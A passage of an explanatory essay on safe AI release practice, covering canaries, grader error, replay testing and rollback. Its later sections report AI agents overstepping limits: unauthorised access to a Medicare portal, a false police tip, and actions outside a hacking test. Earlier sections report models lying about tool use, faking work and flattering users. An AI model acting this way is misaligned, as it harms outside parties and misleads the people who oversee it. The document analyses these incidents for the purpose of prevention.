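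Sticky faults are also easier to miss in a canary. A canary of 5% of these users covers 50 people and 5,000 requests. With random routing, about 40 of those requests go wrong. With completely sticky routing, there is a 66% chance that none of the 50 people is affected.

Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of requests by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of requests per user and *ρ* measures how alike one user's results are, from 0 (no more alike than anyone else's) to 1 (identical). With 100 requests per user and *ρ* at 0.5, the divisor is about 50, so 100,000 requests provide only as much information as 2,000 independent ones. A team that ignores this will think its measurements are far more precise than they are.

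The remedy is to count affected users as well as affected requests. A firm could set a limit on the share of users who get, for example, more than three bad answers in a day. Moving a user to a different server after a thumbs-down would also shorten runs of bad answers, but it would make faulty servers harder to identify unless the firm recorded the move.

### Small losses that add up

A model can slowly get worse even when every step of its release process works properly, if each version only has to match the one before. A website can slow down over many releases in the same way, but a loss of quality is harder to notice because measurements of quality are so noisy.

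Suppose a model answers 80% of a test correctly, and the firm allows each update to score up to half a point below its predecessor. Ten updates that each lose the full half-point will all pass, and the model will end up at 75%. The firm could forbid any loss at all, but it would struggle to enforce that rule. With 1,000 questions per version, chance typically moves the difference between two scores by

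√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 points.

A half-point loss is too small to distinguish from that variation. The firm would need about 51,000 questions for the loss to be twice the typical variation. But if the firm compares the tenth update with the original version, the loss is five points, which is 2.8 times the typical variation with the same 1,000 questions.

A firm should therefore test each update against a fixed reference version as well as its predecessor. It could also set a total allowance for losses, such as one point a year, and deduct each measured loss from it. This would work like an error budget, and engineers who wanted to trade a little intelligence for speed would have to compete for the same allowance. In late March 2026, two changes that Anthropic had made to save time were in effect at once, and either could make Claude seem less intelligent. A user who resumed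 an old session at the default effort got both changes.

If the reference test's questions leak into the training data, later models will score higher without being better, so the firm has to keep the questions private and replace some of them from time to time.

### What Anthropic changed, and whether it worked

After the 2025 incident, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate method of choosing tokens with an exact but slightly less efficient one. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. It promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service and to build tools for investigating users' feedback without weakening their privacy.

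Testing the live service is a sensible response to the routing fault, because a test that goes straight to a healthy server never passes through the faulty router. But it would probably not have caught the fault early. Suppose Anthropic sends 1,000 questions a day through the live service, and answers are right 80% of the time normally and 60% of the time from the wrong servers. At 0.8% misrouting, the daily score falls by fewer than two correct answers. At 16%, it falls by 32, about 2.5 times the score's typical variation. The test would have had a good chance of catching the fault during the surge at the end of August, but not during the three weeks before it.

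The 2026 incident was the first public test of these promises, and the results were mixed. Anthropic could immediately confirm that its API and the servers behind it were unaffected. The new evaluations may have helped with this, although the company doesn't say so. But the evaluations did not at first reproduce what Claude Code users were reporting. InfoQ cites Fortune's report that some users felt "gaslit" by a first response that implied nothing was wrong.

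Anthropic then promised to have more of its staff use the exact public build. It also said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continue the line-by-line ablations. It said it would add soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might reduce intelligence.

The broader evaluations are probably the most useful of these for prompt changes, since the length limits had passed weeks of testing and a longer soak period with the same tests would have changed nothing. A gradual rollout would have helped most with reasoning effort, because Anthropic could have compared complaints from randomly chosen users on medium and on high. The deletion bug is a harder case because its developers saw the change as a way to save time and money, and might not have classed it as one that could reduce intelligence. Anthropic would be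 safer applying the rule to any change in the model's input or thinking time.

Anthropic is also improving its automated code review. Given the faulty code and all the related code, Opus 4.7 found the deletion bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. That is encouraging, but one known bug doesn't show how often the reviewer would miss others or raise false alarms.

Reversals also need checking. According to InfoQ, a Reddit user said the length instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal, and that countering them improved the results. The user quoted the words "short and concise", which are not the ones Anthropic said it had removed, so both accounts could be true. A public record of each prompt version would settle such disputes.

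Some evidence of how Claude has performed since then comes from outside the company. Maier argues that customers cannot check the quality they receive, because the seller controls how much reasoning the model does and publishes the only comparison between its old and new models. He points out that users complained soon after Opus 4.7 was released in April and Opus 5 in July, and that a new version followed within two months each time. He concedes that two cycles prove almost nothing.

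NinjaHawk has tried to measure quality independently through a project called LiveNerf, which first put 2,336 questions to Opus 5.5, four times each. The model got about 97% of them either always right or always wrong, which makes them of little use for detecting small changes. LiveNerf has asked the other 78, the borderline questions, every day since 24 September 2026. Opus 5.5 scored 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. The standard error of each change was 1.8 points, so there was no detectable decline. The first ten days remain the baseline, so a slow decline will eventually show up if it continues.

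This is good evidence against a large decline in the model that Anthropic serves, at least on questions of this kind. It is weak evidence about the reforms to Claude Code, because LiveNerf always uses the same version of the tool, with fixed prompts and settings. This keeps the measurements comparable, but it also means LiveNerf would probably have missed all three of the 2026 faults. Catching them would require a second set of tests that uses whatever version customers currently receive, with its default settings, and leaves some sessions idle for more than an hour before continuing.

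## Replaying real conversations and grading the answers

LiveNerf sends the same questions every day, which is a good way to detect change but covers very little of what people ask a chatbot. Before updating its model, a firm can find out how the new version will answer its own users by replaying their past conversations, much as web engineers replay traffic. Unlike with web traffic, a person or a grader then has to read the new replies.

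OpenAI has tested this idea on a large scale with a method called Deployment Simulation, which it has already used in decisions about releases. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced the method, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) gives the full design and results.

### How Deployment Simulation works

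The researchers start with recent ChatGPT conversations, after software has removed names and account details. They choose a user's message at random, delete everything after it, and have the candidate model write the next reply. An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has listed yet. For each fault they want to track, the researchers write instructions for a grader, freeze them, and use the share of replies the grader flags as their forecast. After the release, they run the same grader on live conversations and compare the two rates.

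They tracked 20 faults. Eleven involve harmful content, such as hate, help with violent crime, or replies that reinforce a delusion. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking was the grader for all 20 and judged only the last reply in each conversation.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of three earlier releases, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It covered only the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they reply, and only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded the API, ChatGPT Enterprise, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to them.

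For the earlier releases, the researchers made their forecasts long afterwards. For GPT-5.4, a stricter test, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, about six weeks after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the live results until the next day, so the final forecasts were blind, even though they were made after the release. After seeing the results, the team corrected two errors in its comparison figures, both of which had made the simulation look better than it was.

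### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's usual test before a release uses "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared this test with the simulation on faults whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

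There are only thirteen cases, covering seven kinds of forbidden content over three updates. Three of the baseline's six misses were for extremism, where the challenging prompts drew no bad answers from any of the models and so predicted no change. With small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the baseline in 16. The simulation therefore looks better, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures. Across all 20 faults, including those with no challenging prompts, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

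The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For example, if the live rate is 10 in 100,000 replies, the forecast might be 15 or about 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. That limit fits the size of the samples, since a fault that rare would appear about once in 200,000 conversations.

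These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies:

| Fault | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation successfully forecast the rise in lying about tools. The rate tripled, and a firm that knew this before the release could have delayed it. But the simulation did not predict that GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional reliance far more often than GPT-5.2 did. Of the 20 faults, encouraging emotional reliance is one of the closest to the harm done by the flattering update of April 2025.

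For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored better than a simple forecast of no change on 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was not significantly better (*p* = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 usually counts as evidence of an improvement). It did better on 8 of the 11 faults whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on the faults that changed most, and a firm can't tell which those are until after the release. The simulation is therefore more useful as a warning of large changes than as a source of exact rates.

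"Calculator hacking" is the study's best evidence that replay can reveal a fault nobody had thought of. GPT-5.1 began using its browser tool to do sums while behaving as if it had searched the web. The researchers later found this behaviour by auditing simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, so the same audit would have revealed it before the release. It was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in ChatGPT during those months, and it was fairly common, so finding it is weak evidence that the audit would find rarer faults.

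Calculator hacking also produced the largest error for GPT-5.4, whose live rate was 21 times the forecast. The researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the live rates, but this one didn't, so the error came mainly from the simulated environment, not from a change in what users asked. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. They suspect they ran the model with different software from the live service, and say they have since fixed this. Anthropic's 2025 faults also came from the software around the model.

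None of these figures measures the grader's mistakes, because the researchers used the same grader before and after the release. If it misses half the replies that reinforce delusions, both the forecast and the rate measured after release will be half the true rate, and the forecast will still look accurate.

Replay has a clear advantage over artificial tests because it is harder for a model to recognise, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into tests and real use, it classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but 99% to 100% of the conversations from traditional tests.

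### Replay with public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat through recent models. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, which people agreed to share in return for free use of older OpenAI models.

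The forecasts were worse but still useful. According to Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Replaying WildChat conversations also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at about the rate seen in live use.

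It did badly on the six faults most tied to tools and multi-step tasks, where the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. That isn't surprising, because users wrote only one or two messages in about two thirds of the conversations, and 3% of the conversations were just a single greeting. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

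Sheahan and Carroll also used GPT-5.4 to grade 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. They acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may have favoured OpenAI's models. Using OpenAI's o3 as the grader barely changed the ranking, but o3 could have the same bias. A ranking made with Petri, a testing tool from Anthropic, almost matched theirs for the 11 models that appeared in both, which is more reassuring.

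### What replay misses and a live canary adds

Deployment Simulation stops after one reply, so it can't show how users react to the new model. If the new model tells a man that his plan to leave his job is brilliant, he may ask for help with the resignation letter. His next recorded message won't show this, because he was replying to the old model.

Long conversations cause a similar problem. The old model wrote all the earlier replies in a replayed conversation, so replaying it can't reveal harm that builds up over weeks of the new model's own replies. OpenAI reports that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its forecasts in early experiments, but its graders looked at only one reply at a time, so they were poorly suited to detecting that kind of harm.

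An experiment with interactive agents suggests that graders can miss many failures when they only read transcripts. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared graders on 144 failures that people had identified. A model that read finished transcripts found 12 of them (8%), while one that talked to the agent and created situations to test it found 87 (60%). The gap arose partly because the transcripts often didn't contain enough evidence for a verdict, and graders that relied on them left about half the cases undecided.

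Replay can also miss faults that nobody has defined. OpenAI's list of 20 has no category for general flattery, so an update like the one in April 2025 might have passed unless the audit caught it. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted no new kind of misbehaviour above about 0.003%, and their audit of live conversations found none. But they assumed that the audit would catch anything occurring at least ten times in the sample, and one success in detecting calculator hacking is not enough to establish that.

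Conversations in which an AI agent acts on real systems are harder to replay. The agent may edit files or send network requests, so testing an unreleased model this way can cause real harm. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses for about 120,000 programming tasks from its own employees. This simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. When a third model had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked the extra information, the third model chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. The simulation can look realistic, but deleting a simulated file doesn't affect users, so the test produces no complaints or reports of lost work.

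Replaying conversations usually misses very rare faults. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, so firms still need tests that deliberately look for dangerous cases. OpenAI has kept such tests, and it reports that GPT-6 Astra responded to challenging requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol.

A live canary fills several of these gaps. Users react to what the new version writes, its tools act on real systems, and it runs on the real serving software. It therefore avoids the mismatch between simulation and live service that seems to have caused most of OpenAI's largest errors. A canary also has a control that runs at the same time, which matters because Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical fault varied more during one model's life than it changed from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt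 may explain part of that variation.

*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) compared test scores for a conversational assistant with the results of live experiments on user engagement, which gives a rough idea of how much live exposure adds. In one later analysis, a combination of test scores identified about 73% of the 62 differences that were significant in live use, and predicted the wrong direction for none of them. The other 27% showed up only with real users. But flattery can raise engagement too, so the firm also has to grade the new model's replies during the canary release.

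### How grader errors hide a rare fault

Say an update doubles the rate of a fault from 0.1% of answers to 0.2%. If the grader never makes a mistake, the number of answers the firm needs from each version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test (one that looks for a change in either direction). The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the change. With rates of 0.001 and 0.002, *n* is about 23,500.

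Real graders make two kinds of mistake. They miss some bad answers and wrongly flag some good ones. If a grader catches a share *s* of the bad answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of the good ones, the share of answers it flags is

*f* + (*s* − *f*) × *p*,

where *p* is the true rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses this formula to turn a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the rate that an imperfect grader reports.

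A grader that catches 90% of the faults and wrongly flags 1% of the good answers would flag 0.01 + 0.89 × 0.001, or 1.089%, of the old version's answers and 1.178% of the new version's. The fault rate has doubled, but the flagged share has risen by only about 8%. With these shares, the first formula gives about 222,000 answers per version, more than nine times as many as with a perfect grader. If the canary and the control each produce 10,000 answers a day, the firm has to wait about 22 days instead of a little over two.

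The two kinds of mistake don't matter equally:

| Bad answers caught | Good answers wrongly flagged | Answers needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23,500 |
| 50% | 0% | 47,000 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 45,500 |
| 100% | 1% | 182,000 |
| 90% | 1% | 222,000 |

A grader that misses half the faults only doubles the sample needed. If it catches every fault but wrongly flags 1% of good answers, the sample must be almost eight times as large, because good answers outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) also concludes that wrong flags account for most of the error when the forbidden content is rare.

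The best remedy is probably to have people recheck the flagged answers. This grader would flag fewer than 600 of the 45,500 answers from each version, which a few people could read in a day or two. If they removed 90% of the wrong flags and kept all the real faults, *f* would fall to 0.1%, and 45,500 answers would be enough.

A firm can also estimate the true rate by reversing the formula:

*p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

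*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It corrects the average, but it doesn't reduce the number of answers needed, because it magnifies chance variation as much as it magnifies the difference. The firm also has to know *f* very precisely. If people check 1,000 good answers to estimate an *f* of 1%, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.3 percentage points, which is three times the original fault rate.

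A simple comparison of two versions doesn't require the exact value of *f* if *f* is the same for both, but it may differ. Suppose the new version writes longer answers and the grader wrongly flags 1.1% of its good answers instead of 1%. That alone raises the flagged share slightly more than a real doubling of the fault would. If the grader wrongly flags only 0.9% of the new version's good answers, the lower rate completely hides a real doubling.

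More data can't correct such a bias. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) simulated repeated decisions about whether an AI agent should adopt updates to itself. When the evaluator was strongly biased towards the updates, a simple rule that relied on its scores led to harm in 2,997 of 3,000 trials. The result was the same with samples of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000. A stricter rule prevented every harmful adoption, though it had less statistical power with the smallest samples. Even the simple rule caused no harm when the bias was mild or absent, so a firm needs to know roughly how biased its grader is before it relies on a large sample.

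### How accurate graders are in practice

The worked example makes an optimistic assumption about the grader's accuracy. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. They generated conversations with it and compared the problems human reviewers found in the full transcripts with those the automatic quality gate caught. In one batch, the gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems. In an overlapping batch of 100 conversations, it flagged nothing, while the reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

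The grader had flagged many of the problems. It wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes described errors in the shopping cart or in how the agent handled a customer's confirmation. But the grader could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. In one test, the customer mentioned a dairy allergy and then asked the agent to confirm the order anyway, and the grader filed that problem under brand voice too.

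The release gate did not use the grader's scores. It blocked a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or failed a fixed technical check. A firm can therefore grade every answer and still have a release gate that responds only to technical failures.

The grader was also better at catching faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language. It often missed faults that depended on several turns, such as an item the customer never ordered. A grader that scores one reply at a time, like those in Deployment Simulation, may have the same weakness.

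Changing the grader during a comparison adds another error. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that a newer version of a grading model ranks the same answers differently. Some rankings reverse even when the same version grades twice, but switching versions raised the share that reversed by 12 percentage points for Qwen models and 35 for Gemma models. A firm that upgrades its grader halfway through a rollout can therefore mistake a change in the grader for a change in the chatbot. It should keep one version throughout, as OpenAI did, and regrade the old answers if it has to switch.

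### Systems that combine replay with a live canary

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a simple way to combine the methods. A new version must first outscore the old one on a fixed set of test cases. It then gets a small share of live traffic, such as 10%, while graders continuously score both versions. If the new version's scores fall, the system automatically returns its traffic to the old one. The live stage matters because a version can do well on selected cases but badly on the wider variety of real ones.

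Airbnb and LinkedIn have described customer support systems of this general kind. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how Airbnb replaced an assistant that handles millions of conversations a month. One model used to decide what to do and write the reply. Now a large model makes the decisions, such as whether to offer a cancellation form, and a smaller model writes the reply.

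Airbnb first replayed live requests through both its old and new systems, showing customers only the old system's replies. It then sent a little traffic to the new system, with an immediate fallback to the old one, and expanded by region and language.

Airbnb set several launch limits on the content of its assistant's responses. No more than 1% could be bad, at least 90% had to be correct, and at least 75% had to be grounded, meaning that the assistant's sources supported them. Graders that Airbnb had checked against experts scored correctness and grounding. On about 1,000 replayed turns, the new system was 91.7% correct and 87.6% grounded, slightly below the old one's 92.6% and 89.8%. It still passed because the limits did not depend on the old system's scores. One development version met the limits for correctness and grounding but failed a separate check for risk, and Airbnb did not expand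 its release.

At the 5% stage of the live test, 1,346 users had the new system and 1,328 had the old one. As the replay had predicted, the new assistant offered to connect people to a human agent much less often, in 2.5% of its replies instead of 9.6%. The share of conversations that went to a human barely changed, from 8.6% to 8.2%, which suggests that the new assistant wasn't leaving people without help they needed. Airbnb could only measure this share live, because it depends on what users do after they read the reply.

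Airbnb's automatic fallbacks depend less on what the answers mean. The assistant switches to a more cautious way of answering if the large model makes an invalid request to a tool, gets inconsistent results or takes too many steps. Separate safety models read the conversation and refer dangerous topics to a person, but they protect one user at a time and don't reverse the release. If a component of the new system fails, operators can use its logs to find the problem and roll back only that component.

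LinkedIn's trigger comes closer to measuring the meaning of answers. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that rewrites the support agent's prompt, usually every week. The software generates many prompts, combines and alters the best ones, and rejects any that break the company's rules. LinkedIn evaluates the agent on past support conversations and tries new ways of working in low-traffic parts of the service first. Graders score the answers for grounding, relevance and completeness, and the rollout software uses those scores, together with other signs of regression, to decide whether to deploy a change or restore the previous version.

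In a two-week test on live traffic, LinkedIn gave half of its users the new system and half the old one. The share of questions that customers resolved without human help rose by 9 percentage points. The test covered the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the rollback trigger contributed.

The trigger also depends on a grader that agreed with human reviewers 87% of the time on 100 support chats. Agreement fell to 76% when LinkedIn removed the grounding score, and to 67% when the grader gave only one overall score. Scoring qualities separately improved agreement, but the 87% figure doesn't show how many bad answers the grader catches. If 5% of answers are bad, a grader that approves everything misses all of them and still agrees with the reviewers 95% of the time.

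LinkedIn also reports that the new agent made unsupported claims in fewer than 0.1% of its answers in simulation. That test used only 100 past conversations, each run several times. Even if the agent made no unsupported claims in 100 different conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and rerunning the same conversations provides little evidence about how the agent would handle others.

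## What a rollback cannot undo

LinkedIn's rollout software can restore the previous version of its support agent when the grader's scores fall, but this doesn't help a customer who has already followed a wrong answer. Engineers usually call a release reversible if they can go back to the old version. The word can also promise more than that, so it helps to separate three abilities:

- restoring the old version;
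- stopping the faulty version from reaching anyone else;
- repairing the effects it has already had.

A firm may be able to stop a faulty update from spreading, switch off a faulty feature, or restore an earlier version without being able to do the other two. CrowdStrike stopped distributing its faulty file after 78 minutes, but the computers that had already crashed stayed down. Tesla did not yet have a fix for false braking when it switched off the features responsible on some cars. OpenAI was able to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025, but this took about 24 hours, and some users still had the flattering version during that time.

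A canary makes it easier to restore the old version, which is still running for the control group, and its trigger can stop the new one. It does not repair anything. It only reduces the number of effects that need repair, which is roughly

*q* × *R* × *T* × *h*,

where *q* is the canary's share of traffic, *R* is the number of requests a day, *T* is the number of days before the firm stops the fault, and *h* is the chance that a request does harm. At 1% of traffic, a fault that runs for eight weeks does as much harm as the same fault at full traffic for about 13 hours. But this formula counts every harmful effect equally. That is reasonable for failed page loads, which are all much alike, and much less so for an AI agent, since a single action can do more damage than thousands of others.

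### Advice and downloads

In 2025 doctors at the University of Washington described a 60-year-old man who replaced salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT about cutting salt from his diet. He became paranoid, began to hallucinate and spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors never saw his conversation, so ChatGPT's role is uncertain. If it did suggest bromide, rolling back the model the next day would not have helped him, because he had already received the suggestion.

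A firm could try to repair such harm by warning people, as carmakers do in a recall. It would search its stored conversations for the bad advice and write to the users who received it. The grader from the earlier example catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If one answer in 1,000 is bad, about eleven of every twelve warnings would go to people who had received good advice. If staff first removed 90% of the wrong flags, almost half the warnings would be correct, which is probably accurate enough when the danger is serious. Some of the recipients would already have acted on the advice, though, and the firm would have no address for anyone else it had harmed.

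A model is even harder to withdraw once its developer has published the weights, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model. In April 2024, a Microsoft research team published a model called WizardLM-2, then took it down about a day later because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then people had already downloaded the model, and some put their copies back online.

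Publishing weights in stages helps only a little. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest. If the small models had caused trouble, it could have held back the larger ones, but it could not have recalled those already released. It is safer to offer a model through the company's own servers first, where a canary and rollback still work, and publish the weights later.

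### The return of GPT-4o in August 2025

A rollback can also do harm. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu at the same time. Many users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others had become attached to it. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Plus subscribers could have it back, and by 12 August it was in the menu for all paying users.

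Altman said OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways. He also called it a mistake to remove, without warning, models that people depended on in their work. OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, probably several hundred thousand people given ChatGPT's size.

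OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, so the change was fully reversible in the engineering sense. It is less clear whether OpenAI should have restored it, since GPT-4o scored almost three times as high as GPT-5 on the company's own measure of sycophancy. GPT-4o may have been harming some of the people who most wanted it back. Still, suddenly withdrawing a chatbot is a bad way to treat someone who has come to depend on it for whatever reason.

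The same problem can arise in a rollback. Hardly anyone will miss a version withdrawn after a one-day canary, but a harm such as dependence may take three months to detect, and by then some people in the canary will have become dependent. Firms should therefore remove a version in stages, just as they would release one. If OpenAI had first removed GPT-4o for 1% of users for a week, it would very likely have heard the same complaints from far fewer people.

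### Two agents that acted on outside systems

A chatbot's bad answer does harm only if somebody believes it or acts on it, but an agent can act directly, including on systems owned by people who have never used the agent.

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on emails and texts the government tabled in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI later told Services Australia, which runs Medicare, that the model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model saw patients' records or deleted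 data.

A month later, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. Claude submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. The page contained no description, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes.

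Neither company noticed at the time:

| | Medicare portal | Police tip |
|---|---|---|
| The model acted | 19 June (Australian time) | 18 July |
| The company found out | By 12 August, up to 54 days later | 28 September, 72 days later |
| The company told the agency | 10 September, after 83 days | 7 October, after 81 days |

OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, after a separate incident in July involving Hugging Face. Its notice went to a public inbox that Services Australia checked once a day, so staff read it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and how it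 had handled its response.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the false tip in its own test logs. The Philadelphia police didn't know about it until the company told them. They then found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

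### Why an internal stage did not contain the effects

Both incidents happened in internal testing or training, which a cautious firm completes before exposing any customer to a new model. A rollback would not have helped in either case. Anthropic had been selling Haiku 4.5 since the previous October, so there was no new version to reverse.

A small first stage limits how many users receive a new version, but an agent's actions also affect the people who run the systems it contacts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test of Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability by the UK's AI Security Institute. The test consisted of 43 runs, very little traffic by the standards of a web service, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of the runs (21%), the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and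 organisations.

An internal test may not be isolated either, even when its designers believe it is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

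Detection can also be slower inside a company than outside it, because there may be no user to complain. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four cases. The fourth dated from January 2026, but staff found it only in August, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed and that they discovered while assembling material for the outside evaluator METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other case as serious. All four cases came from tests built by the same partner, so a search that began with the riskiest tests had much better odds of finding one than a random sample did. If the cases had been scattered at random among the 481 million transcripts, a sample of a million would have had less than a 1% chance of including one.

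The direct damage was small in both the Medicare and the Philadelphia cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports "minimal real-world impact" from the false tip and similar cases. The size of the rollout stage had little to do with this. If a spam filter had not caught the tip, detectives might have spent days on it or questioned an innocent person. The error was also easy to correct, since the police could have discarded the tip once they knew it was false, but nobody told them for 81 days.

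### Limiting permissions as well as traffic

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, a November 2026 paper about agents that propose changes to themselves, treats traffic as one of several things a canary should limit. A firm can also restrict which tools the agent may use and how many times, which data it may see, and how long it may run. For an agent that only reads and summarises, limiting its share of traffic may be enough. For one that can change records, the paper suggests either a shadow mode, in which the agent's actions don't take effect, or human approval of each action.

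Human approval of each action can be practical in a canary even where it would be impractical at full traffic. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 tasks a day, and each involves three actions that change something outside the company. A 1% canary produces 3,000 of these actions a day. If a reviewer needs 20 seconds for each, review takes about 17 hours, roughly a day's work for two people. At full traffic, it would take more than 200 people.

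The firm eventually has to remove the approvals, and the agent will then act without prior review. Widening an agent's permissions is therefore a release in its own right, and it is best done separately from raising the traffic so that engineers can tell which change caused any new problems.

Software should enforce the limits, because a model can misread an instruction. Anthropic had instructed Claude not to open or log in to accounts, buy anything, give out personal details or make destructive submissions. According to Bot Mutiny, the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. A program that blocked all submissions would not have relied on Claude's judgment of what was destructive. The paper also prefers fixed checks, such as a list of permitted tools or a restriction on network access, and warns against relying on a trained classifier alone where a violation would be unacceptable.

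Such limits can block legitimate research. An agent that researches medical spending needs to consult websites, and many of them provide their data only after the visitor fills in a search form. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches this behaviour. That protects outsiders well but makes the tests less like real use.

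For actions the agent does take, the paper recommends compensating actions, which counteract an earlier action without erasing it. If an agent has ordered the wrong part and emailed a customer about it, the firm can cancel the order and send a correction, but it may have to pay a cancellation fee, and the customer has still read the first email. The firm also needs a complete log of what the agent did, or it won't know what to compensate for. In Philadelphia the compensating action was a message to the police, which Anthropic could have sent the same night if it had known.

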